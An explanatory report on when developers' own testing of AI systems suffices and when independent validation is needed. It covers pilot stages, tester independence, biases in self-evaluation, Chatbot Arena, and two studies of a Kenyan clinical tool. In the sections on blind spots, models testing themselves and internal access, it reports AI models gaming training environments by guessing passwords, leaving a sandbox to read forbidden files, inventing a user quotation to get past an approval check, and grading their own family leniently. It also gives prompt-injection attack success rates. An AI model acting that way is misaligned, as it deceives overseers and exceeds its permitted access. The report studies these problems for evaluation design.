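# Independent testing of AI systems at the pilot stage: when internal evaluation is enough and when external validation is needed

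## What is a pilot, and what makes a test independent?

A pilot is a trial in which a limited group uses an AI system on real work for a limited time, before a decision on full deployment. Hospitals pilot software that reads X-rays, police forces pilot face recognition, and government offices pilot tools that summarise files or draft letters. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models do something similar when they give a new model to a few chosen customers first. The company that built the system, the body that uses it, or an organisation with no part in building or using it must then judge how it performed. These evaluators differ in what they know and what they stand to lose from a bad result.

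Internal evaluation is testing by the organisation that built the system, whichever of its teams does the work. External validation is testing by an organisation that neither built the system nor will operate it. Testing by the operator, the organisation that uses the system in its work and is responsible for its effects, falls between the two. In a joint review, the developer and operator plan, run or examine the tests together.

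Suppose a company sells a tool for benefit claims to a government department, which is the operator. The tool reads a claim and its supporting documents, then drafts a decision to award or refuse the benefit, with reasons. A caseworker reads the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it.

### The stages before full deployment

The company first tests the tool offline by running it on claims that caseworkers decided last year and comparing its drafts with the decisions on file. This does not affect any claimant, but the files are complete, while new claims often are not. Offline results only partly predict live behaviour, so engineers go on to further stages. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites an interview study by Shankar and colleagues titled "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production".

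In silent running, the tool works on live claims, but the caseworkers never see its drafts. The department stores the drafts and later compares them with the caseworkers' decisions, or with a better standard if it has one. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* gives nearly the same definition for hospitals. A children's hospital did this with a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model made predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months of 2024, no clinician saw them, and the researchers scored them against the actual stays.

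Unlike offline testing, silent running exposes the system to the real mix of cases, such as half-finished forms, a new type of payslip or a rule that changed in April. It is also easier to get approved. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that when British hospitals first ran a chest X-ray tool silently, their governance teams could treat it as a service evaluation because nothing in patient care changed. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that, for the same reason, silent running cannot directly establish any saving in workload or reporting time.

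The next stage is a limited live pilot, in which ten caseworkers in one office might work from the drafts for eight weeks, on simple claims only. This is the first stage at which a bad draft can cost a claimant money. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), a proposal for testing software that routes tasks through AI workflows, restricts this stage to low-risk tasks and keeps a fixed fallback and a way to hand tasks to a human. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds stopping criteria written in advance.

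An expanded pilot includes more offices and harder claims, and usually yields enough cases for a proper comparison. The department can use a stepped-wedge design, giving the tool to one group of offices at a time, in random order, and comparing the offices that have it with those still waiting. Full deployment follows, with every office using the tool on every kind of claim it covers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows that step only after tests of the monitoring and of rollback (the ability to return to the old system).

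The names of these stages vary more than their order. Silent running is also called shadow mode, silent deployment or a silent trial, and software engineers call a small live release a canary. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found widely differing terms for silent trials in health care and no formal guidance on how to run one. Silent running is a borderline case of a pilot because the system does real work but nobody uses its outputs yet.

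At every stage, the department needs to know which version of the tool it is testing. If the company switches to a newer language model in week five, the results from the first four weeks are for a version no longer in use. The usual remedy is to lock the version so that nobody changes it during the test. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* cites a dissenting view in clinical AI from Rosenthal and colleagues, who argue that freezing a model is increasingly unrealistic and that trials should permit updates under their own governance, with continuous monitoring. Locking the version still seems better for an eight-week pilot, but it may not be for a year-long one.

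### Who can do the testing

The team building an AI system tests it all the time. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of the US government agency NTIA's review of AI accountability, cites access to the relevant material and, at that date, more mature methods as arguments for self-assessment. Its argument against is that a firm may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would.

A separate team in the same company has some independence from the developers. On the Space Shuttle, one IBM team developed flight software and another checked it, and the two reported to different organisations within the firm. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter from a US review of Shuttle software, says such a team saves time and money because it already knows the system. The chapter also warns that the team shares the developers' environment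 and culture, so it is prone to overlook what they overlooked, and that peer pressure can affect how promptly it reports.

The operator knows things the developer doesn't. The department's caseworkers know which claimants leave half the form blank and which refusals a tribunal will overturn. But the department has spent public money on the tool and may have announced the savings, so it is unlikely to be neutral.

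The contract determines whether a test by a paid outsider, such as a consultancy or a university group, is really an outside test. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, a consultant who acts for the supplier and under its control is still doing the supplier's own assessment. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) similarly treats work by outside contractors as self-assessment unless robust safeguards against conflicts of interest are in place.

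A government laboratory has no commercial interest in the system it tests. In the benefits case, though, one part of the state would be testing another's system, and Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, do not regard a regulator as genuinely independent when it audits the state's own automated systems.

The remaining group is uninvited outsiders, such as journalists, academics, charities and claimants. They have no contract with the developer and normally little access to data or models, and they mostly arrive after deployment. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, argue that developers cannot find every critical flaw, particularly when people use a system in settings its makers never considered, and that outsiders bring different expertise and approaches. Outsiders have more trouble getting a finding to someone who can act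 on it. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting systems, and only three let the reporter stay anonymous. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know what channels existed. A pilot in one office, on confidential claims, gives outsiders very little to examine.

The literature often sorts these testers into first, second and third parties, but sources define "second party" differently. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, it is whoever has a user's interest in the product, such as its purchaser. For Hartmann and colleagues, it is a contractor working with the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) is closer to ISO/IEC, defining it as the other side of a contract, or someone that side hires, with public procurement as the example. In the benefits case, the phrase could therefore mean the department or a consultancy paid by the company selling to it. To avoid this ambiguity, this report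 uses "operator" and "contracted outsider" from here on. The meaning of "external" also varies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "external auditor" for one hired by the audited organisation and "third party" for one that organisation has not hired.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Engineers who check software for spacecraft and weapons distinguish three kinds of independence. NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, a handbook page on when a project must bring in separate checkers, requires all three.

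Technical independence means the testers took no part in building the system and form their own view of the problem. The National Academies committee also wanted them to have their own tools or, where sharing was unavoidable, to check the shared tools separately, in case a fault in a tool hid a fault in the software. Managerial independence means a separate chain of command. The testers decide what to examine, how and when, and ideally report their findings to the developers and senior management at the same time. Financial independence means the development organization does not control the testers' budget.

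A tester can have one kind of independence and lack the others. Say the company pays a university group to test the benefits tool. The academics did not build it and they bring their own cases and scoring, so they are technically independent. If the contract lets the company choose which claim types they test and when they report, they are not managerially independent. They are not financially independent either, since the company pays them and may not pay them again. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, are in a similar position to the company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) finds that outside evaluations typically happen when the developer opts in or pays for them.

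The department's audit office could also test the tool. The auditors had no earlier involvement with the tool, and they report to the head of the department, not to the team introducing it. But that team pays for their time from the project's budget, so cutting the budget also cuts the audit. NASA had a similar arrangement for the Shuttle. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, who was outside the Shuttle programme, but the programme paid for part of the office's Shuttle work.

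In the remaining case, which is easier to miss, nobody pressures the tester, but the company still largely determines the test. For example, a government laboratory has its own budget and director but can run the tool only through the company's test software, on the company's sample of claims and with the company's scoring rules.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) study a related problem and distinguish authority over a test's design from control of the resources needed to run it: computing power, data, funding and access to the models. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents by national AI safety institutes, Kenya's institute created tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no document shows that Kenya ran a model. It is unknown whether Kenya could have repeated the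 evaluation alone. In the twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues also examined, authority over the design without control of the resources never produced more than partial independence. They therefore add two conditions to freedom from influence: the evaluator must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time.

None of this strictly requires the developers and checkers to have different owners. The US Navy had one of its laboratories write software for the Trident submarines and another check it, and the National Academies committee classed that as independent on all three counts. NASA's handbook is stricter about companies. It bars checkers who belong to a firm associated with the developer or who have even a perceived conflict of interest.

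Distance can also delay findings. The US Air Force told the committee that the further a checking team was from the developers, the later its findings reached them. In an eight-week pilot, a finding that arrives in week ten is too late to inform the decision.

Independence also does not guarantee impartiality. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. A charity that campaigns against automated benefit decisions could be independent without being impartial.

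### An outside tester is not the same thing as new data

Medical papers often use "external validation" for a test on another hospital's patients, even when the developers ran it. A clearer name is "new-data validation", which means testing on data from places or times that the developer did not use, whoever runs the test. Who runs the test and which data they use are separate choices, and for the benefits tool they combine as follows.

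| | Old data: claims from the offices and months used in development | New data: claims from other offices or later months |
|---|---|---|
| **Own tester** (the company) | Can show that the tool works as its makers intended and that an update has broken nothing. Cannot show how it copes with unfamiliar claims, or rule out tuning to the test. | Can show whether accuracy holds up elsewhere or later. Cannot rule out a flattering choice of offices, measures or results to publish. |
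| **Outside tester** | Can show whether the company's figures are reproducible and its scoring sound. Cannot show performance elsewhere, because any gap in the data remains. | Can show whether accuracy holds on claims the company neither chose nor saw. Cannot speak for offices outside the sample or, if the drafts stay hidden, for the effect on decisions. |

The children's hospital only just belongs in the top right-hand cell. Its researchers tested their own model on admissions from a later period, but at the same hospital. The bottom left-hand cell suits what NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) calls claim validation, a check on whether a system performs as its maker claims. This check gives a fairly clear yes or no, but the maker chose the claim. NTIA contrasts it with evaluation against criteria that do not come from the maker.

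A hidden test set, made of cases that the developer has never seen and cannot tune the system to, does not by itself make a test external validation. Suppose the department holds back a thousand claims from the same offices and year as the claims used to develop the system. Testing on them guards against tuning, but it doesn't show how the system would perform at an office across the country where half the claimants are seasonal workers.

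### Verification, validation and impact evaluation

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. Validation checks whether it does what people need it to do in the conditions where they will use it. Impact evaluation measures what changes for the people affected once the system is in use, compared with what would have happened without it.

The definitions of verification and validation follow software engineering usage. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) takes its definitions from IEEE 1012, an engineering standard (current edition IEEE, 2025). ISO/IEC uses these terms differently. It defines verification as confirming claims about past events or results, and validation as confirming that claims about an intended future use are plausible.

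A British cross-government testing guide, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, has an example that fits the benefits tool well. A claimant is eligible if they have an income under £20,000 and savings under £5,000. Verification includes checking that the tool turns down someone who earns exactly £20,000. Validation has to deal with claimants who give their income as a weekly figure or send a photograph of a payslip. In these cases, the tool may apply the rule correctly but use the wrong income figure.

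The tool could pass both and still do harm, for instance if tired caseworkers began to sign whatever it drafted. *TRIAGE* makes this point about diagnostic software, whose usefulness depends on better decisions as well as accurate outputs. An impact evaluation of the benefits tool therefore needs a primary outcome, which is the one result chosen before the trial starts to judge the tool by. One candidate is the share of refusals that a tribunal later overturns. Silent running cannot measure this, because the tool can affect refusals only once caseworkers act on its drafts. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials for learning how a model behaves away from its training conditions, and prospective studies, above all randomised trials, for measuring the effect on patients.

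## What goes wrong when developers test their own systems?

Verification, validation and impact evaluation all leave choices to whoever runs them, and a developer has reasons to prefer some results to others. The figures can therefore mislead even when the team is honest. Of the problems described here, only deliberately rigging a comparison and knowingly burying a bad result require bad faith.

### Choosing the metric, the comparator and the cases

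Suppose the company selling the benefits tool wants one accuracy figure. It could count the drafts that caseworkers sign unchanged, or the decisions that tribunals uphold. It could compare the tool with the slowest office or the average one, and it could include or leave out claims with missing pages. An honest team can end up with the flattering options because its engineers think first of the claims they designed the tool for. The choice becomes dishonest when someone picks the comparison after seeing the results.

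A system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model and its testing, often contains such comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 65.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% when Anthropic ran it on the same test software, and 64.7% on OpenAI's own. Anthropic's lead was 7.9 points or 0.7 points, depending on the software. The company disclosed both GPT-5.2-Codex scores and put the higher one in its summary table. A less scrupulous developer could have published only the lower score and truthfully said that both models had run on the same software.

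The choice of test cases can matter even more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, covers prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. On 40 coding scenarios, an automated attacker from an outside firm, Gray Swan, succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without extra protection. A stronger version of the attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on the same scenarios. Anthropic published both results and will use the stronger attacker in future. If it had tested only with the weaker one, the card's figures would have been accurate but would have understated how often such attacks can succeed.

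### Tuning to the test

Developers test repeatedly as they build. Say the benefits tool gets 30 of 500 test claims wrong. The engineers study those 30, change the tool and run the same 500 again. The score rises, but accuracy on new claims probably rises by less, because some of the changes help only with the claims the engineers studied.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, makes a similar argument about an earlier Anthropic system card, the one for Claude 4. Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots (copies of the model saved during training) and used the results to guide the training. The writer infers that Anthropic's unstated rule was to continue until the model passed enough of the tests. Any model released under such a rule will necessarily pass most of the tests, so a pass is weak evidence that the model lacks the faults the tests were meant to catch.

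The risk that a developer will fit its system to its own tests depends on how closely the training resembles them. Anthropic says in its September 2026 system card that its alignment tests share no prompts, tooling or detailed scenarios with training, except where marked. This limits how directly training can fit the model to the tests, but the company can still use the results to decide when to stop training.

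In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much familiarity with a test can raise a model's score. They kept the training budget fixed and increased the share of training data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on models' answers, from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena, the organisation that runs the site, objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items judged by a language model, so the result doesn't carry over to rankings based on human votes. The objection is fair for the rankings, but developers often test their own products with a fixed set of cases and an automatic judge, as ArenaHard does.

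### Picking the best of many versions

Now suppose the company builds ten versions of the benefits tool, each of which would be right on exactly 80% of claims in the long run. It scores each version on a separate random sample of 500 claims. Chance alone will spread the scores. The standard error, which is the typical size of that chance variation, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points.

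The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The highest-scoring version will therefore score about 1.54 × 1.8 ≈ 2.8 points too high on average, and the company will announce about 82.8% for a tool that is right 80% of the time. The excess is about 1 point with two versions and about 4 points with fifty. Testing each version on 2,000 claims instead of 500 would halve the excess. If the company retested the winning version on 500 new claims, the expected score would fall back to 80%.

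Picking the best of ten versions inflates its score less when the team tests all ten on the same 500 claims. Versions of one tool tend to fail on the same hard claims, so an easy or hard sample raises or lowers their scores together, and one version is less likely to score well above the rest by luck. If the correlation between any two versions' scores is ρ, the expected excess is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with separate samples, so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it from 2.8 points to 1.4. But if the 500 claims happen to be easy, all ten scores will be too high, and the more often the team reuses the set, the more it tunes the tool to those claims.

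This can happen without anyone cheating. An engineer who releases the top-scoring version is doing the job properly, and if the versions really differ, that version is probably one of the better ones. But its announced score is misleading because it comes from the same test used to choose it, and readers can't correct for that without knowing how many versions were tested. Picking the highest score can also be the cautious choice. For many of its dangerous-capability tests on Opus 4.6, Anthropic used whichever snapshot scored highest, so chance would tend to make the model look more dangerous than it is.

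### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. A provider could test unreleased versions on the site, see their scores privately and publish only the version it liked best. Singh and colleagues combined records of two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected a sample of live contests from January to March 2025, in which they found 27 unreleased versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta was testing its versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and it had 43 counting those on the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks.

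The researchers couldn't see those private scores, so they ran a trial with models from Cohere, the company where several of them work. They entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, but a provider can still benefit from the noise by publishing only the higher score.

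The two sides disagree widely on how much a provider could gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage, and at about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena says the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes arrive. The identical copies had intervals of roughly ±21 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is nearly 11 points, and the best of ten equally good versions would gain about 16 points, which is closer to Arena's estimate. A gain of 100 points would require versions that differ in quality, and part of that gain would then come from the provider finding its better model.

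Both sides have something at stake. Cohere competes with the companies it criticises, as the researchers acknowledge, and Arena is defending its own leaderboard. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets any provider test several unreleased versions and withdraw them. But if Arena tested a model before release, it now marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted after release. Collecting new votes is the right way to correct a lucky score, but it doesn't show the public how many versions the provider tried.

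### Ambiguous results and launch dates

Some results could support more than one conclusion, and the developer usually chooses between them. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic describes a test of whether its model could run an online influence campaign. A copy without safeguards scored within the range the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are sensible, but the use of simulated people would cast just as much doubt on a low score, and it is hard to know whether the company would have raised it then. People tend to look harder for flaws in results they don't want, usually without noticing. Writing down what each range of scores will mean before running the test leaves less room for this bias.

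In a harder case, described in the February 2026 card, Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model's benchmark scores had roughly reached the level where they could no longer rule this out on their own. Anthropic ruled it out anyway, mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful supporting software. These employees knew the job and the model better than almost any outsider, but they worked for the company that wanted to release it. Anthropic does not always interpret the evidence in its own favour. In September it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents.

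A launch date makes it more tempting to interpret results favorably, because more testing would mean delay. Suppose the benefits pilot runs for eight weeks and the minister has announced a national launch in week nine. If a worrying result arrives in week seven, the team has time to explain it but not to repeat the test. Anthropic describes similar pressure in the February card, warning that compressed timelines may lead teams to accept test code changes they don't fully understand.

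### What developers leave out of their reports

Even a fair test can mislead if the developer alone decides whether to publish the result. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. It scored their reporting on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. Scores ranged from 0 (nothing reported on the topic) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation and put it in context). The average was 0.77 for developers' reports, 0.56 for companies' release reports taken alone, and 2.64 for outside evaluations.

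The gap probably overstates the difference. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for each topic, so those studies nearly always covered it, but they counted developers' reports whether or not the reports covered the topic. The scale also measures detail, not soundness, so a badly designed test could earn a 3 if the report described it fully.

Changes within a single developer's reports are better evidence of deliberate omission, because the developer has already shown that it knows how to report the information. Meta reported bias tests in some detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models but only vaguely for its most recent release. Across developers, reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. In ten interviews, developers gave some of the reasons. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly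 affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies stay silent on the environment to avoid looking bad.

Leaving out a known bad result to protect sales is bad faith, but some gaps have other causes. Interviewees also complained of missing methods and too few staff, particularly for privacy and labour conditions. Outsiders can't fill all the gaps. They can test a model for bias, but need the developer to release the underlying data to find out how much electricity its training used.

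### Blind spots shared by builders and testers

The committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's software warned that checkers who share the developers' culture overlook what the developers overlooked. Something similar happened in the training of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had the model practise tasks on simulated computers, and some of these opened on a login screen without supplying a password, so the training rewarded guessing one. Anthropic had checked the simulated computers for such loopholes, but with older, weaker models that missed some. It also hadn't rechecked old environments after improving its methods. A later audit found that about half of them either rewarded cheating or left an opening for it.

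Nobody had hidden anything. The checks assumed that the next model would look for loopholes about as well as the last one had.

External testers bring different assumptions from developers and can catch problems that developers miss. During external testing of Fable 5.1, a partner let the model send code to a compiler outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rates this incident as low severity, but says that external evaluators caught it and other recent incidents that its own evaluations missed. The partner had also missed an earlier case, and discovered that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test only when it searched its records.

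### Models that help to test themselves

Developers now use their own models to build tests, run them and grade the results, mainly because of the volume of testing. For the September 2026 alignment assessment, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, and its experts read hundreds by hand.

Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated it. The company acknowledges in the February card that a misaligned model, one with goals its makers did not intend, could use such work to influence its own results. It judged the risk insignificant, partly because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model. An outside critique, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, objects that Anthropic acknowledges this circularity without resolving it. The objection has some force because searching for such goals relies partly on the same kind of testing.

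Even without any hidden goal, grading by models can go wrong because models from one family may make the same mistakes. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of a check for deliberate underperformance in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 transcripts. In September, Claude Opus 4.8 judged how often Mythos 5.1 reasoned about being graded during training. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that if the evaluators come largely from the same family, their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions.

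AI graders may also favour models from their own developer. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, the first of its models to do so since Opus 4.7. Hiding the author's name removes that cue, but not the assumptions the grader shares with the model it is grading.

Switching to another company's model may not be enough either. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, built automatic judges of AI news answers from the reasoning and labels of human experts. These judges matched expert consensus substantially better than a leading model without that calibration on every measure of source quality. The researchers tested this only on news, and their firm, Forum AI, benefits from the conclusion because it builds independent evaluations. Still, the result suggests that, as a precaution,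 any developer could have experts grade a sample by hand and check how often the model agrees with them.

Anthropic has also tried using a model as a reviewer. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the September alignment assessment and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented those discussions. The model's review described the draft as accurate and unusually candid but listed some omissions, including two further observations of concerning behaviour. Anthropic published the review and replied that both observations came from external partners and that it needed third-party approval to describe them. Readers might not otherwise have known that anything was missing. But Anthropic owns the model, wrote its instructions and decided whether to publish the review.

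### What internal teams do better

The strongest argument for internal testing is access. Anthropic could test Fable 5.1 throughout training, with and without safeguards, and examine the model's internal activity. It could also search its own staff's everyday use of the model, where it found that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs it monitored. In one case, the model invented a quotation from a user to get past an approval check before a deletion. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 outputs has only about a 5% chance of appearing in an outside test of 500 cases.

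Internal teams also know when the system has changed. Gray Swan, the firm behind the prompt-injection attacks, found that it had mislabelled some runs for earlier system cards as tests without the model's extended reasoning, when a new default setting had switched the reasoning on. The developer's engineers would have been more likely to know about the new default.

Developers can also fix the faults they find, while an outside tester can usually only report them. After discovering the password guessing, Anthropic audited every simulated computer in that part of the training, removed the faulty ones from future runs and added exercises to discourage cheating.

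A company may also look harder for faults when the results stay private. NTIA suggests that pressure to open internal evaluations to outside scrutiny may make self-examination less rigorous. When the benefits company keeps a bad result private, it mainly has to fix the fault. If it has to publish every fault it finds, competitors, journalists and claimants' lawyers can see them too. The company can avoid that by testing fewer difficult claims or writing vaguer reports.

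NTIA took this point from trade associations for software companies and insurers, whose members would make the disclosures, and it cites no measurements. The incentive is still plausible, but secrecy helps claimants only if someone inside the company acts on the findings. NTIA notes that this depends on how the findings circulate and how much management cares. An engineer who discovers that the tool misreads weekly payslips might repair it in an afternoon. But if a manager postpones the repair until after the launch, the department will approve the tool without knowing about the fault.

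## How far do developers' results differ from independent ones?

The most direct way to see how much self-testing matters is to compare a developer's results with independent results for the same product. Few AI pilots have had both kinds of test. A tool for clinics in Nairobi has, and its two sets of results differ less than they appear to.

### Penda Health's own study

Penda Health runs a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has about three years of medical training. During a visit, Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that looks for mistakes. A green tick means it found none, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can open or leave. A red alert pops up on the screen, and the officer must acknowledge it but can still ignore the advice. Penda designed the tool, so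 it is both developer and operator.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to officers who had the tool with visits to those who didn't, 39,849 in all. All but one of its authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. OpenAI also paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the 108 physicians who rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

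The physicians did not know which officers had the tool. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 on history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. After a settling-in month, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than officers without it. However, the physicians often disagreed with each other. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether there was an error ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

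The headline number of visits seems to be wrong. The paper's table lists 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without, a total of 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the first figure as 20,859, so somebody probably swapped two digits. The difference of 270 visits hardly affects the findings, but an outside checker would probably have caught the mistake.

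In the first month, officers often ignored the tool's red alerts, so managers and colleagues began coaching them, and Penda told each officer how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% among officers for whom the tool ran silently, without showing them alerts. The error reductions therefore reflect the combined effect of the tool and the coaching.

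Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. In the group with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. OpenAI reported this result in its announcement, under a headline about fewer errors.

### The randomised trial

A second study, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), began four days after the first ended. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them. PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored the trial, and the Gates Foundation funded it.

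The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered patients who came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or specialist care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six family physicians in Kenya decided which events counted as failures. Neither the callers nor the panel knew which officers had the tool.

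Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that the tool reduced treatment failure.

The trial was more independent than the first study, but not completely so. Three Penda employees were among its authors, and two of them held stock options in the company. One of those two, Robert Korom, had also led the first study and helped design the trial. Researchers outside Penda did the statistical analysis. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool, but had no part in the trial.

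### How the adjusted ratio can favour the tool

The odds of treatment failure are the number of patients for whom treatment failed divided by the number for whom it did not. Without any adjustment, the odds ratio is

(102 / 4,591) ÷ (94 / 4,560) ≈ 1.08,

which slightly favours having no tool. The adjusted ratio of 0.77 favours the tool, and it comes from the same patients. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

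| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 6 of 600 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, yet the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because Clinic A has sicker patients and most of the tool group went there. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis compares patients within each clinic and then combines the comparisons, so the uneven mix doesn't distort the result.

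In the real trial, the share of patients who saw an officer with the tool varied widely between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585, and at Kawangware 329 and 24. The researchers randomised officers, not patients, and each clinic had only about six officers, so a few assignments could change the share considerably. If clinics where many patients saw an officer with the tool also had more failures for other reasons, the raw rates would make the tool look worse than it was. The estimates for individual clinics fit this explanation, since 14 of the 16 favoured the tool.

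The adjustment also allows for differences between officers, so one busy officer with many failures changes the adjusted ratio less than the raw rate. Such an adjustment is standard for a trial that randomises clinicians, and the adjusted figure is the better estimate. But it depends on a statistical model fitted to only 196 failures.

News reports can easily confuse adjusted odds with actual numbers. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR, reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the fall in the adjusted odds of failure, but the actual number of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

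### Why both Penda results can be true

The first study counted errors in notes, while the trial's primary outcome was what happened to patients. Errors were far more common than treatment failures. Korom and colleagues calculated that the tool prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits, or about 7 per 100. That was a 13% reduction, which implies that the physicians found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool. Treatment failed for only about 2% of the trial's patients, because most primary care patients get better even if the officer's plan has a fault.

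If the tool prevents 13% of treatment errors and failures fall in the same proportion, the failure rate would drop from 2% to about 1.75%. The trial's designers had planned for a much larger drop, from 2% to 1%. Under their assumptions about statistical power and clustering, detecting the smaller drop would take roughly 130,000 patients. Bilal Mateen of PATH, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it can't rule out the modest one we would expect from the first study.

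The two studies mostly agree where they measured similar things. The trial's panel reviewed notes from 2,000 visits and rated officers who had the tool higher on diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. Neither study found a significant difference in how patients fared. Most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing the first study's result on errors with the trial's result on patients.

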